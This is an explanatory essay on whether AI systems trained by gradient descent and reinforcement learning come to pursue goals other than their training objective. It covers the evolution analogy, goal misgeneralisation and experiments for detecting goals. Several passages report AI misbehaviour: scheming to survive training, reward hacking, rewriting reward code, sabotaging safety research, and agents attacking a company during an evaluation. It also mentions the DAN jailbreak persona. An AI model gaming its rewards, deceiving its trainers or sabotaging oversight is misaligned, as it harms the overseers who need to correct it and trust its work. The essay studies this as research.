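Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers write a training process that sets these numbers automatically. It scores the network's output by a training objective, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, a method called gradient descent. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Most developers then train it further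 by reinforcement learning, which gives its answers a numerical reward and makes answers that earn more reward more likely.

The argument from evolution has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people, who represent goals and act on them, but who want things like food, sex, status and children rather than fitness.
3. Training also shapes a system by how well it scores on an objective.
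4. So a trained system may come to want something other than its training objective.

The evidence about misleading cues and small families supports the argument's claim about people. The dispute is about whether training resembles natural selection in the relevant ways, and whether the argument's "may" means that a mismatch is possible, likely or almost certain.

### Inner and outer objectives

The comparison is older than today's AI systems. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that animals learned from reward for millions of years before our ancestors could plan, and that the rewards were events that reliably correlated with reproduction.

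*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary that AI researchers still use. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is a search through possible networks, and it could produce one that is itself an optimiser. There would then be two objectives, one that training uses to adjust the network and one that the network uses to choose what to do.

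In one example, a network learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise.

| Maze | A network that wants doors | A network that wants red things |
|---|---|---|
| Training: all doors are red | Goes to the door | Goes to the door |
| Later: doors are blue, and other objects are red | Goes to the blue door | Goes to a red object |

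Both networks get full marks in training, so we can't tell them apart by their scores. Similarly, we couldn't tell two rats apart by how often they pressed a lever until the pellets lost their value.

The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is to match the network's own objective to the training objective. The outer alignment problem is to match the training objective to what the programmers intend. Evolution can illustrate only the inner problem, because natural selection has no intentions.

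They used humans as their example. In their view, most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules of thumb that selection has favoured, while people also search for ways to reach goals and so do completely new things, like building computers or deciding to have no children. But they warned in a footnote that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offered it as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist, and relied on other arguments to make their case.

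The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out the possible results of training more fully. A system that does well in training might want what its trainers rewarded, the reward itself, or something that merely went along with reward. People are an example of the last kind, because they want things that merely went along with what evolution selected for. A system might also want something unrelated, and do well in training only to protect its chance of getting that thing later.

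### A stronger claim

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known current form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated it with our taste for sweet and fatty food. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large once technology gave them Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, Soares expects that the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't last.

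In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as claiming that we learn little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how selection or training produced it. This is a much stronger claim than that a mismatch is possible.

On the book's website, *Human Values Are Contingent* supports this claim with a guess about why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. Early humans needed to predict one another and had similar brains, so selection could favour people who predicted others' reactions by simulating them in themselves. These simulated reactions then affected their real feelings. A language model has no human body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it must learn to predict people in some other way, which needn't involve sympathy.

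One objection is that people do care about children, which is fairly close to caring about fitness. In a 2022 essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares answers by imagining an offer to kill you and use your atoms to maximise your genetic fitness. Most of us would refuse, although someone who wanted fitness above all else would accept.

The offer shows that people don't want fitness, but it doesn't show that their wants were unpredictable. An anthropologist who watched people 100,000 years ago would have seen parental love, empathy and revenge rather than an attempt to have as many babies as possible. She could have predicted correctly that love, empathy and revenge would still motivate people today. She could hardly have predicted ice cream, because that depended on what people with an old taste for fat and sugar would learn to make. So we may learn more about a system's future behaviour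 by watching what it pursues in many situations than by reading its training objective.

### What selection and training change

Natural selection changes how common genes are. Genes influence how a brain grows, and the brain then learns from experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will act.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, agree that this difference matters. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome fits into about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

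They think the difference makes real friendliness less likely in machines. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, and genes that made people real friends were a simpler way to make them look like friends. A network can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so training can make it give friendly answers without making it really friendly.

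*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, reaches the opposite conclusion. Breeders must wait for a useful variant to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter on every example, so it should be better at removing unwanted behaviour. Developers also choose what a system learns from, much as breeders control the lives of their animals. Breeding wolves into dogs worked quite well, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay admits that a superintelligent dog might still replace us with better owners. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that careful people could keep breeding animals for both intelligence and friendliness until the animals were far more capable than we are.

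Both sides argue from the size of the genome, but we can't tell from it whether gradient descent would use a network's extra capacity to imitate kindness or to produce concern for people. Dog breeding is some evidence that deliberate selection can produce animals that suit us, but breeders never had to deal with a dog that understood what they were selecting for.

Not everyone thinks that the difference between genomes and networks ruins the comparison. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in an evolving trait follows the slope of fitness, just as a parameter follows the slope of its score:

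change in a trait = heritable variation × slope of fitness

change in a parameter = step size × slope of the score

On this view, a language model's learning from examples in its prompt corresponds to an animal's learning within its lifetime. Those examples don't change the model's parameters, just as a person's experience doesn't change her genes. Evolution and training do resemble each other in how they move towards higher scores. But neither equation has a term for what the resulting animal or network represents, so we can't use them to work out what it wants.

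### Having a concept of the objective

Selection can only favour traits that vary, and ancestral humans did not vary in how much they wanted inclusive fitness, because none of them had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues noticed this problem in 2019. Nothing early humans saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA existed, so a desire for genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which is much harder to represent than food or pain.

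One reason people don't want fitness is that their ancestors had no concept of it. That reason doesn't apply to language models, which have read about fitness, reward and their own kind of training before reinforcement learning begins. According to the essay on selective breeding, a developer can also write down the values a model should have and train it on the document.

But a model won't necessarily want whatever its developers describe. As the essay acknowledges, a model can represent human welfare without that representation influencing what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to someone who learns to predict what drunk people will say, which doesn't require getting drunk.

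Having the concept could also lead a model to want the reward itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses this possibility in *Fitness-Seekers*. Reward is a simple goal, and a system that wants it doesn't have to work out why doing well in training would serve some other purpose. The same reasoning applies to other things that determine which systems survive selection. Unlike humans, such a system would want the criterion that shaped it.

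### Is a human lifetime a better comparison?

Several critics think we should compare training to what happens to one person between birth and adulthood. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches them up like this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with broadly human abilities.)

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
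|---|---|
| Genome | The code that engineers write to train and run the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because Byrnes expected engineers to design a learning method themselves, just as the builders of aeroplanes worked from an understanding of flight instead of breeding flying machines. He wrote that inner alignment would be very difficult either way.

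Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution works on two levels, unlike AI training. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Then the organism dies, most of what it learned disappears, and natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes. AI developers don't train a model for a billion steps, delete it, and then adjust its starting point by a single step.

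He also rejects the idea that our ancestors were a system in training and we are the same system deployed. Each modern adult learned from scratch, in a different environment from our ancestors'. Differences in behaviour between people today and people 100,000 years ago are therefore differences between two training runs, not one trained system's response to a new situation.

This isn't true of everyone. The first women to take the pill, around 1960, had grown up without it, and they didn't need a new upbringing to want sex without pregnancy. But the example helps Pope in another way. If the training objective for a person is the reward her brain produces, not her fitness, then contraception isn't a failure, because it leaves the pleasure of sex intact.

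Many people turn down reward, which shows that goals and reward can differ within a lifetime too. Many have heard that heroin is intensely pleasurable and have no wish to try it. Most parents would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure if switching it on would kill their child. Defenders of the lifetime comparison generally accept this, so their comparison also supports the conclusion that what shapes a mind need not become what it wants. But it suggests a smaller gap than the comparison with evolution does. People who grew up with affectionate dogs tend to like dogs, and gaining much more power would not change that.

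However, human brains may not learn from reward alone, so a person who turns down pleasure may tell us little about a system that learns only from reward. A psychological hedonist would also deny that the parent who refuses the machine is giving up reward, since the parent would find the thought of the child's death unbearable.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the hope that engineers could raise a machine like a child. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they argue that an upbringing works because of the child's brain, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same history. This is a good objection to copying human childhoods, but it isn't a reason to prefer the comparison with evolution, which also produced human values through human brains.

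The disagreement partly continues one that psychologists have had about people. Answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning method, while Cosmides and Tooby give lifetime learning less weight. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to Cosmides and Tooby's view. Whether the comparison with evolution or with lifetime learning explains more depends on whether most human motives are inborn or learned.

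More recently, Byrnes has worried that an AI's motives could come to fit its reward too well. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) considers a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does and keeps adjusting its motives to predict reward more accurately. If the reward depended on people's approval, the AI might force them to approve. Such a close fit would solve the inner alignment problem without reducing the outer one.

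### Turner on what reward does

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that researchers had been wrong from the start to speak as if a system trained by reinforcement learning would try to get reward. Turner thinks reward is better understood as something that changes the system.

A simple version of the method he had in mind shows why. Suppose a robot picks up a piece of rubbish with probability *p*, which depends on one parameter, *θ*:

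*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*))

Each time the robot picks up rubbish and gets a reward *r*, training changes the parameter:

*θ* ← *θ* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If *θ* starts at 0 and each reward is 1, *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.71 and 0.76 over three rewarded attempts. If *r* is 0, *θ* and *p* stay the same. The reward determines the size of the change, but the robot doesn't have to receive *r* as an input or represent it. Training could make the robot better at noticing rubbish and reaching for it without giving it any interest in reward.

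If the robot discovers that a person presses a button to deliver the reward, Turner questions whether it would want to press the button itself. Its training strengthened whatever led it to put rubbish away, and pressing the button would train it to care about buttons instead. If it wants the rubbish put away, it therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

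Reward works here much as food does in Thorndike's law of effect. But Turner allows that reward can strengthen thoughts and goals as well as movements. This puts him closer to Dretske, who held that a history of reward can give an animal a goal.

Turner's argument has exceptions, some of which he mentions. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this will be so rewarding", the pleasure may strengthen that thought, and they may come to care more about reward. A system might also plan by predicting the reward each option would bring, which requires it to represent reward. In 2023, Turner added a note saying his essay was about model-free methods like the one described earlier. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do produce systems that aim at reward.

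Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system wouldn't understand reward early in training, so training would strengthen other motives first. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he says he hadn't realised that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Their training data also includes claims that clever AI systems try to maximise reward, and the models might act accordingly. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it without deliberate encouragement.

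He also thinks many people misread the evidence. Developers often say a model is "reward hacking" when it finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a set of tests into a program that was supposed to calculate them. The model's goal may have been to get the reward, but it may just as well have been to pass the tests, or the model may have learned a habit of taking shortcuts.

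### What one counterexample can show

Turner uses evolution to criticise easy inferences from selection to goals. People had argued that if training selects systems for getting reward, it will produce systems that want reward. He answers that natural selection favoured fitness but didn't produce animals that want fitness, so the inference isn't valid in general.

Evolution works as a counterexample despite all the differences between genomes and networks, because a single exception refutes a general rule even if it doesn't closely resemble the other cases the rule covers. Anyone who claims that a trained system must want its training objective therefore needs a reason specific to that kind of training.

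Evolution is much weaker evidence about how often a mismatch occurs. Many species have evolved without wanting fitness, but as far as we know, only one has been able to think about it. The billions of people who have each learned their own values are a larger sample, but their brains and sources of pleasure are nearly the same. We can't use either sample to estimate how often a language model will end up with goals other than its training objective.

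Pope goes further and says we should stop citing evolution when we forecast AI, once we understand why humans diverged from evolution and see that the cause is absent from AI development. He makes this claim about how fast abilities will grow, and a similar one about goals. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't make everything else about evolution irrelevant, and that by this standard we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. The objection seems right, but it shows only that evolution is still relevant, and we need the comparison less as we learn more about how a particular system was trained.

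Evolution also can't show which goal training will produce. In *The behavioral selection model* (2025), Redwood Research proposes a more direct principle, that we should expect a system to have motives whose resulting behaviour causes training to keep them. This rules out motives that make the system score badly, but a model that wants to help, one that wants reward and one that wants to survive training for some later purpose could all give the same answers. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the principle leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its motives and changes them. People have done this too, for example by deciding that strangers matter as much as their neighbours, without any change in their genes.

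## How to tell what a trained system is pursuing

Systems with different goals can do equally well in training, so researchers have to change the situation to tell them apart, as psychologists do with rats. This is easier with machines, because researchers can copy a trained system exactly, change one thing and compare what the copies do.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

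The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the problem. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way picked up the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent, since an agent can run into a coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

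We can't tell from moving the coin whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time.

| What might control the agent | When the coin moves | When it can pass through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| It heads for the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
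| It heads for the wall | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
| It represents being far to the right, and heads there | Goes to the end | Goes through |
| It has a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles | Goes to the end | Goes through |
| **What the agent did** | **Went to the end** | **Went through** |

The two tests are evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the coin or the wall, but they can't show whether it represents a goal or only has a habit of moving right. An experimenter could try a level where the only route to the end starts with a long detour to the left. An agent with only the habit would get stuck, so taking the detour would be some evidence that the agent represents the end of the level. Getting stuck would tell us less, since an agent could want to reach the end and be unable to work out the route. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show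 that a network has learned to search for ways of reaching an objective.

The researchers also found that the system's internal predictions of reward did not match what the agent did. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Yet the actor moved the agent straight past the wall. The critic helps to train the actor but doesn't choose its moves, so someone who had looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

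More varied training largely prevents the failure. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

### Any behaviour maximises something

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. For any behaviour, we can invent a utility function that the behaviour maximises. If a function assigns 1 to the exact series of buttons the CoinRun agent pressed and 0 to every other series, the agent got the highest possible score. Similarly, a stone lying in a field maximises a function that rewards lying still. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it behaves as if it maximised *some* utility function.

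Attributing a goal to a system is informative when it lets us make testable predictions about behaviour we haven't yet seen, or when it identifies a mechanism. "It goes right" meets the first condition because it predicts that the agent will run through the wall.

Researchers can also limit in advance what counts as a goal. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues counted only particular squares as goals. They compared how well a path fitted a system heading for one of those squares with how well it fitted one following some fixed rule. A path to the wrong square had a probability of more than 0.999 of being goal-directed. For a system that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was less than 0.07. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider only reward functions that give reward in a few situations, and ask whether behaviour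 is close to the best possible for many of them.

These restrictions rule out the stone's utility function, but they don't show how a system produces its behaviour. A network that stored the right move for every square would produce the same paths as one that represented the destination.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on prediction. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained some of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they offered each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

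They tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object. The probability that an agent prefers A to B is then

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, and we can predict this without offering it that pair. When Brown and Young held back a quarter of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of them. Training did not require this consistency, since the mazes rewarded only one object.

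After the second round, the agents often still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when it no longer brought any reward. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history, using a simple model partly inspired by theories of conditioning. This fits Skinner's view that a history of reinforcement explains behaviour. The scores don't show that an agent represents the objects as outcomes, since it might just react more strongly to crosses than to rings.

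It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time.

### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) outline an outcome devaluation experiment for an agent that is built from a language model, acts over many steps and sees the results. They don't run it, but an invented example shows what it would involve.

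Suppose an agent can run two programs, one that produces blue vouchers and one that produces green ones. Training rewards it for each voucher it hands in at a counter.

We can't devalue the reward itself because, as Turner pointed out, the agent may never see it, so we devalue an outcome that the agent could represent, such as blue vouchers. We take both programs away, give the agent vouchers of each colour, and stop rewarding it for handing in blue ones. We continue training until it leaves the blue vouchers alone, which corresponds to a rat refusing pellets in its cage. Then we stop training, bring back the programs and hide what they produce. If the agent now runs the blue program less, devaluing the vouchers has changed an action that it didn't practise in the meantime.

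A second copy of the agent should go through the same procedure with green vouchers devalued instead, to check whether the extra training made the agent less active in general. Adams and Dickinson's experiment with two foods used the same kind of control.

We also need to know whether the agent has learned which program makes which voucher. We can test this by making blue vouchers arrive just as often when the agent doesn't run the blue program, and seeing whether it stops running the program. This is better than asking the agent, which might answer correctly but not use this knowledge when it acts. The programs should have meaningless names, so that the agent can't work out from the names which vouchers they make.

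Writing in the prompt that blue vouchers are now worthless would be much quicker, but the result would be harder to interpret. Experimenters often do something similar with people, such as the students in Málaga who read that gold would now cost them money. But a language model was trained on many descriptions of people who stop working for worthless things. It might stop because that is what usually follows such a sentence, or because it treats the sentence as evidence of what the user wants.

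| What controls the choice of program | Blue vouchers lose value in separate training | The prompt says that blue vouchers are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | Keeps running the blue program | Keeps running it |
| A goal, acquired in training, of getting valuable vouchers | Runs it less | Runs it less |
| A tendency to do what the prompt suggests | Keeps running it | Runs it less |

Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control they call a told copy. This is the same model before its training with the vouchers, with a written account of that training in its prompt. If the told copy also stops running the blue program, the stated version of the test can't show that training gave the agent a goal. (If the told copy doesn't stop, we have to check that it can use such an account at all, because a small model may not be able to.)

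The told copy might still have a represented goal. It could read that blue vouchers are worthless, conclude that the blue program is now pointless, and choose the green one for that reason. But this goal would come from the prompt and might disappear with the next conversation. The stated version is therefore better evidence of what an agent is pursuing at the moment than of what it would pursue under other instructions.

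### Reading the result

An agent, like a rat, could pass the test without planning step by step. As *Predictive representations* (2024) points out, it could instead store a prediction of where each action eventually leads. We can detect this by changing where the actions lead instead of what the outcomes are worth. Suppose each program makes a sealed box, and a machine turns the boxes into vouchers. While the programs are unavailable, the agent learns that the machine now turns the first program's boxes into green vouchers and the second's into blue. An agent that works through the steps will switch programs at once. One that relies on stored predictions won't, even though it also represents the vouchers.

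A trained system, like an animal, may fail for several reasons. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies one of them with small language models playing a puzzle game, in which a familiar action sometimes fails and the model has to decide whether to try something else. Training by reward could make the models either more or less likely to switch, depending on how often they were already succeeding with the right alternative. If a model never tries the alternative, no reward can strengthen it. An agent's persistence with a useless action therefore needn't be a sign of determination, since the agent may have had no chance to learn to switch.

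*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) also adapts Tolman's latent-learning experiment. Language models first learned from their own answers, without anyone checking or rewarding them, and improved somewhat. Once rewards began, they improved more than models that had been rewarded throughout. Tolman's rats showed a similar pattern after exploring the maze before there was food in it. But the rats had apparently learned where things were, whereas the models may just have become better at producing answers. The result shows that some improvement doesn't depend on reward, but it has little bearing on whether the models represent a goal.

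### How much of its ability does a model use?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal given in the prompt. This is different from what learning theorists call goal-directed action. A model should score badly if it could have done better, but not if it lacks the ability to do the task.

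In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is inaccurate, so a careful model takes several. Everitt and colleagues first test how well the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job. From this they calculate how tall a tower it could build if it took as much care in the larger task:

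goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and that the model can measure blocks well enough to build one of 18 but builds one of 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all since superseded. Most did not use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. One model's output said that it should probably measure each block several times, but it moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable property of each model.

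A model can have goals and still score low. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which could compete with careful measuring, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Good habits could also produce a high score, even if the model doesn't represent the outcome.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts. Each model did the same task twice, with a different consequence for success each time, such as lives saved in one country or another. Judges who didn't know the consequences then compared the two texts. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour, so a model that says it prefers an outcome may not work harder to bring it about.

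### Is there a fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement only shows how well a system fits the model a researcher chose to describe it.

It is hard to tell what a system is pursuing when nothing it does changes the outcome. If every path through a maze leads a mouse into the same black hole, wandering at random works as well as heading straight for it, so we can't tell from the mouse's path whether it was trying to get there. This is a good reason to test systems in situations where their choices affect the outcome.

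Goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can test the distinctions they care about by offering a different cheese, or by feeding the mouse something else first and seeing whether it still goes for the cheese. The answer will never be complete, because we could always add more distinctions, but that doesn't make it depend on the observer.

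Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be found inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a second group of networks to tell from the parameters alone which task each had learned. The second group did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different arrangements of parameters can do the same job.

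The result shows that raw parameters can be very hard to read, but not that there was nothing to find. Anyone could probably have identified each network's task by giving it some data to sort. The networks also only put points into categories, so they had no outcome to pursue. It makes more sense to look for a represented goal in a network's activity while it is working towards an outcome.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

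In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid written out as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to how well it did.

The model pursued its goal less consistently when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

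Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid's layout from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probe could usually place the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the grid as the probe reconstructed it. Many of these mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid, and the model may still have been heading for the goal.

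But the prompt had already shown the model where the goal was, so it isn't surprising that the model contained that information. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, as with the critic in CoinRun. To show that a representation helps to cause behaviour, researchers have to change it and check whether the behaviour changes too. When Arghal and colleagues did this, the model's moves changed only if they altered all its layers at once, at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer where the probe had found the information had no effect. They therefore leave open whether these representations guide the model's moves.

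In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found activity in the network that indicated where it would later move and push the boxes, and they could make the network follow a different plan by altering that activity. The network was trained with a model-free method, so a system can learn to plan even if its training method involves no planning.

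Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller example in a language model writing rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, the model had internal features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. The planned rhyme was therefore a represented goal, but it lasted for only one line. We can't tell from this result whether the model has aims that persist between conversations.

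### What models learn from cheating

If a model learns to exploit flawed tests and then behaves differently elsewhere, we may find out something about what the rewards strengthened.

Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that let the models get the reward without doing the work. The models later had access to a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, and in rare cases they rewrote it. Turner's caution about reward hacking applies here too, since the models may have wanted to pass the task rather than to get reward, or may have learned to edit any file that blocked their progress. We could separate these explanations by letting a model change its reward in a way that doesn't affect whether it passes the task, since only a model that wants reward has a reason to do so.

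In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that as a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also became more willing to sabotage safety research and to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. They had given the model information about ways of cheating, then trained it by reward on tasks with flawed tests. In another version of the experiment, the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but showed much less of the other bad behaviour.

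A single habit of cheating can't easily explain this, because both versions of the model learned to cheat. What they learned about other situations seems to have depended on what cheating meant in their training. This could happen without a new goal if the rewards strengthened a character that the model already knew from its training text, such as someone who breaks rules. Schulz and Scheuber cite evidence for this kind of effect in a model rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its written reasoning began to mention characters such as DAN, a persona people had used to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. Researchers can test this explanation by removing the internal feature linked to the character and checking whether the bad behaviour remains.

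### What a claim about motives needs

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a security evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. A claim like this is more specific than saying that the agents behaved badly, and it needs evidence that rules out other motives for the attack.

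If researchers could rerun such an attack many times in a sealed simulation with copies of the agents, they could vary what the attack would achieve.

| Change before the rerun | If the agents want to understand the scoring | If they want the answers | If they habitually probe any system they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the scoring fully | They don't attack | They attack | They attack |
| Supply the answers but hide the scoring | They attack | They don't attack | They attack |

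These predictions are simplified, since agents may have several motives or may not believe what the researchers tell them. Even a clear result would not show whether the agents wanted to understand the scoring for its own sake or to get a higher score. To find out, researchers could make the score worthless to the agents and see whether they still tried to learn how the scoring worked. Simply telling them that the score no longer counts would raise the same problem as telling an agent that its vouchers are worthless.

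The agents' written reasoning and messages are evidence too. They are most useful if the agents wrote them before acting, and if deleting or changing them alters what the agents do. Otherwise the stated reasons may be no more accurate than those the shoppers gave for choosing their stockings. Rajcic and Søgaard also warn that reading such records by hand is highly subjective. To reduce this problem, several people could classify the records without knowing which motive the researchers suspect.

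### Goals without evidence of feeling

Like the tests on rats, none of these tests can show that a machine feels a desire. Asking the machine how it feels doesn't help much either. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three language models from other developers to predict how a *person's* answers would change after reading the same texts, and the models predicted the direction and size of both changes. So GPT-4 may have given the answers its training text made likely. This doesn't prove that it felt nothing, since a model that was really anxious might have given the same answers.

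*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment that doesn't rely on words. A language model would explore a maze containing gold and mould, with no written feedback. Experimenters would shift the model's internal activity in a direction associated with doing well whenever it chose a move that led to gold, and in the opposite direction whenever a move led to mould. If the model learned to seek the gold, and changed its behaviour when the experimenters reversed the shifts, a state inside it would be working as a reward. This would be better evidence than a questionnaire could provide that the model has a state that plays one of the roles of pleasure, but the model might have such a state without feeling anything.
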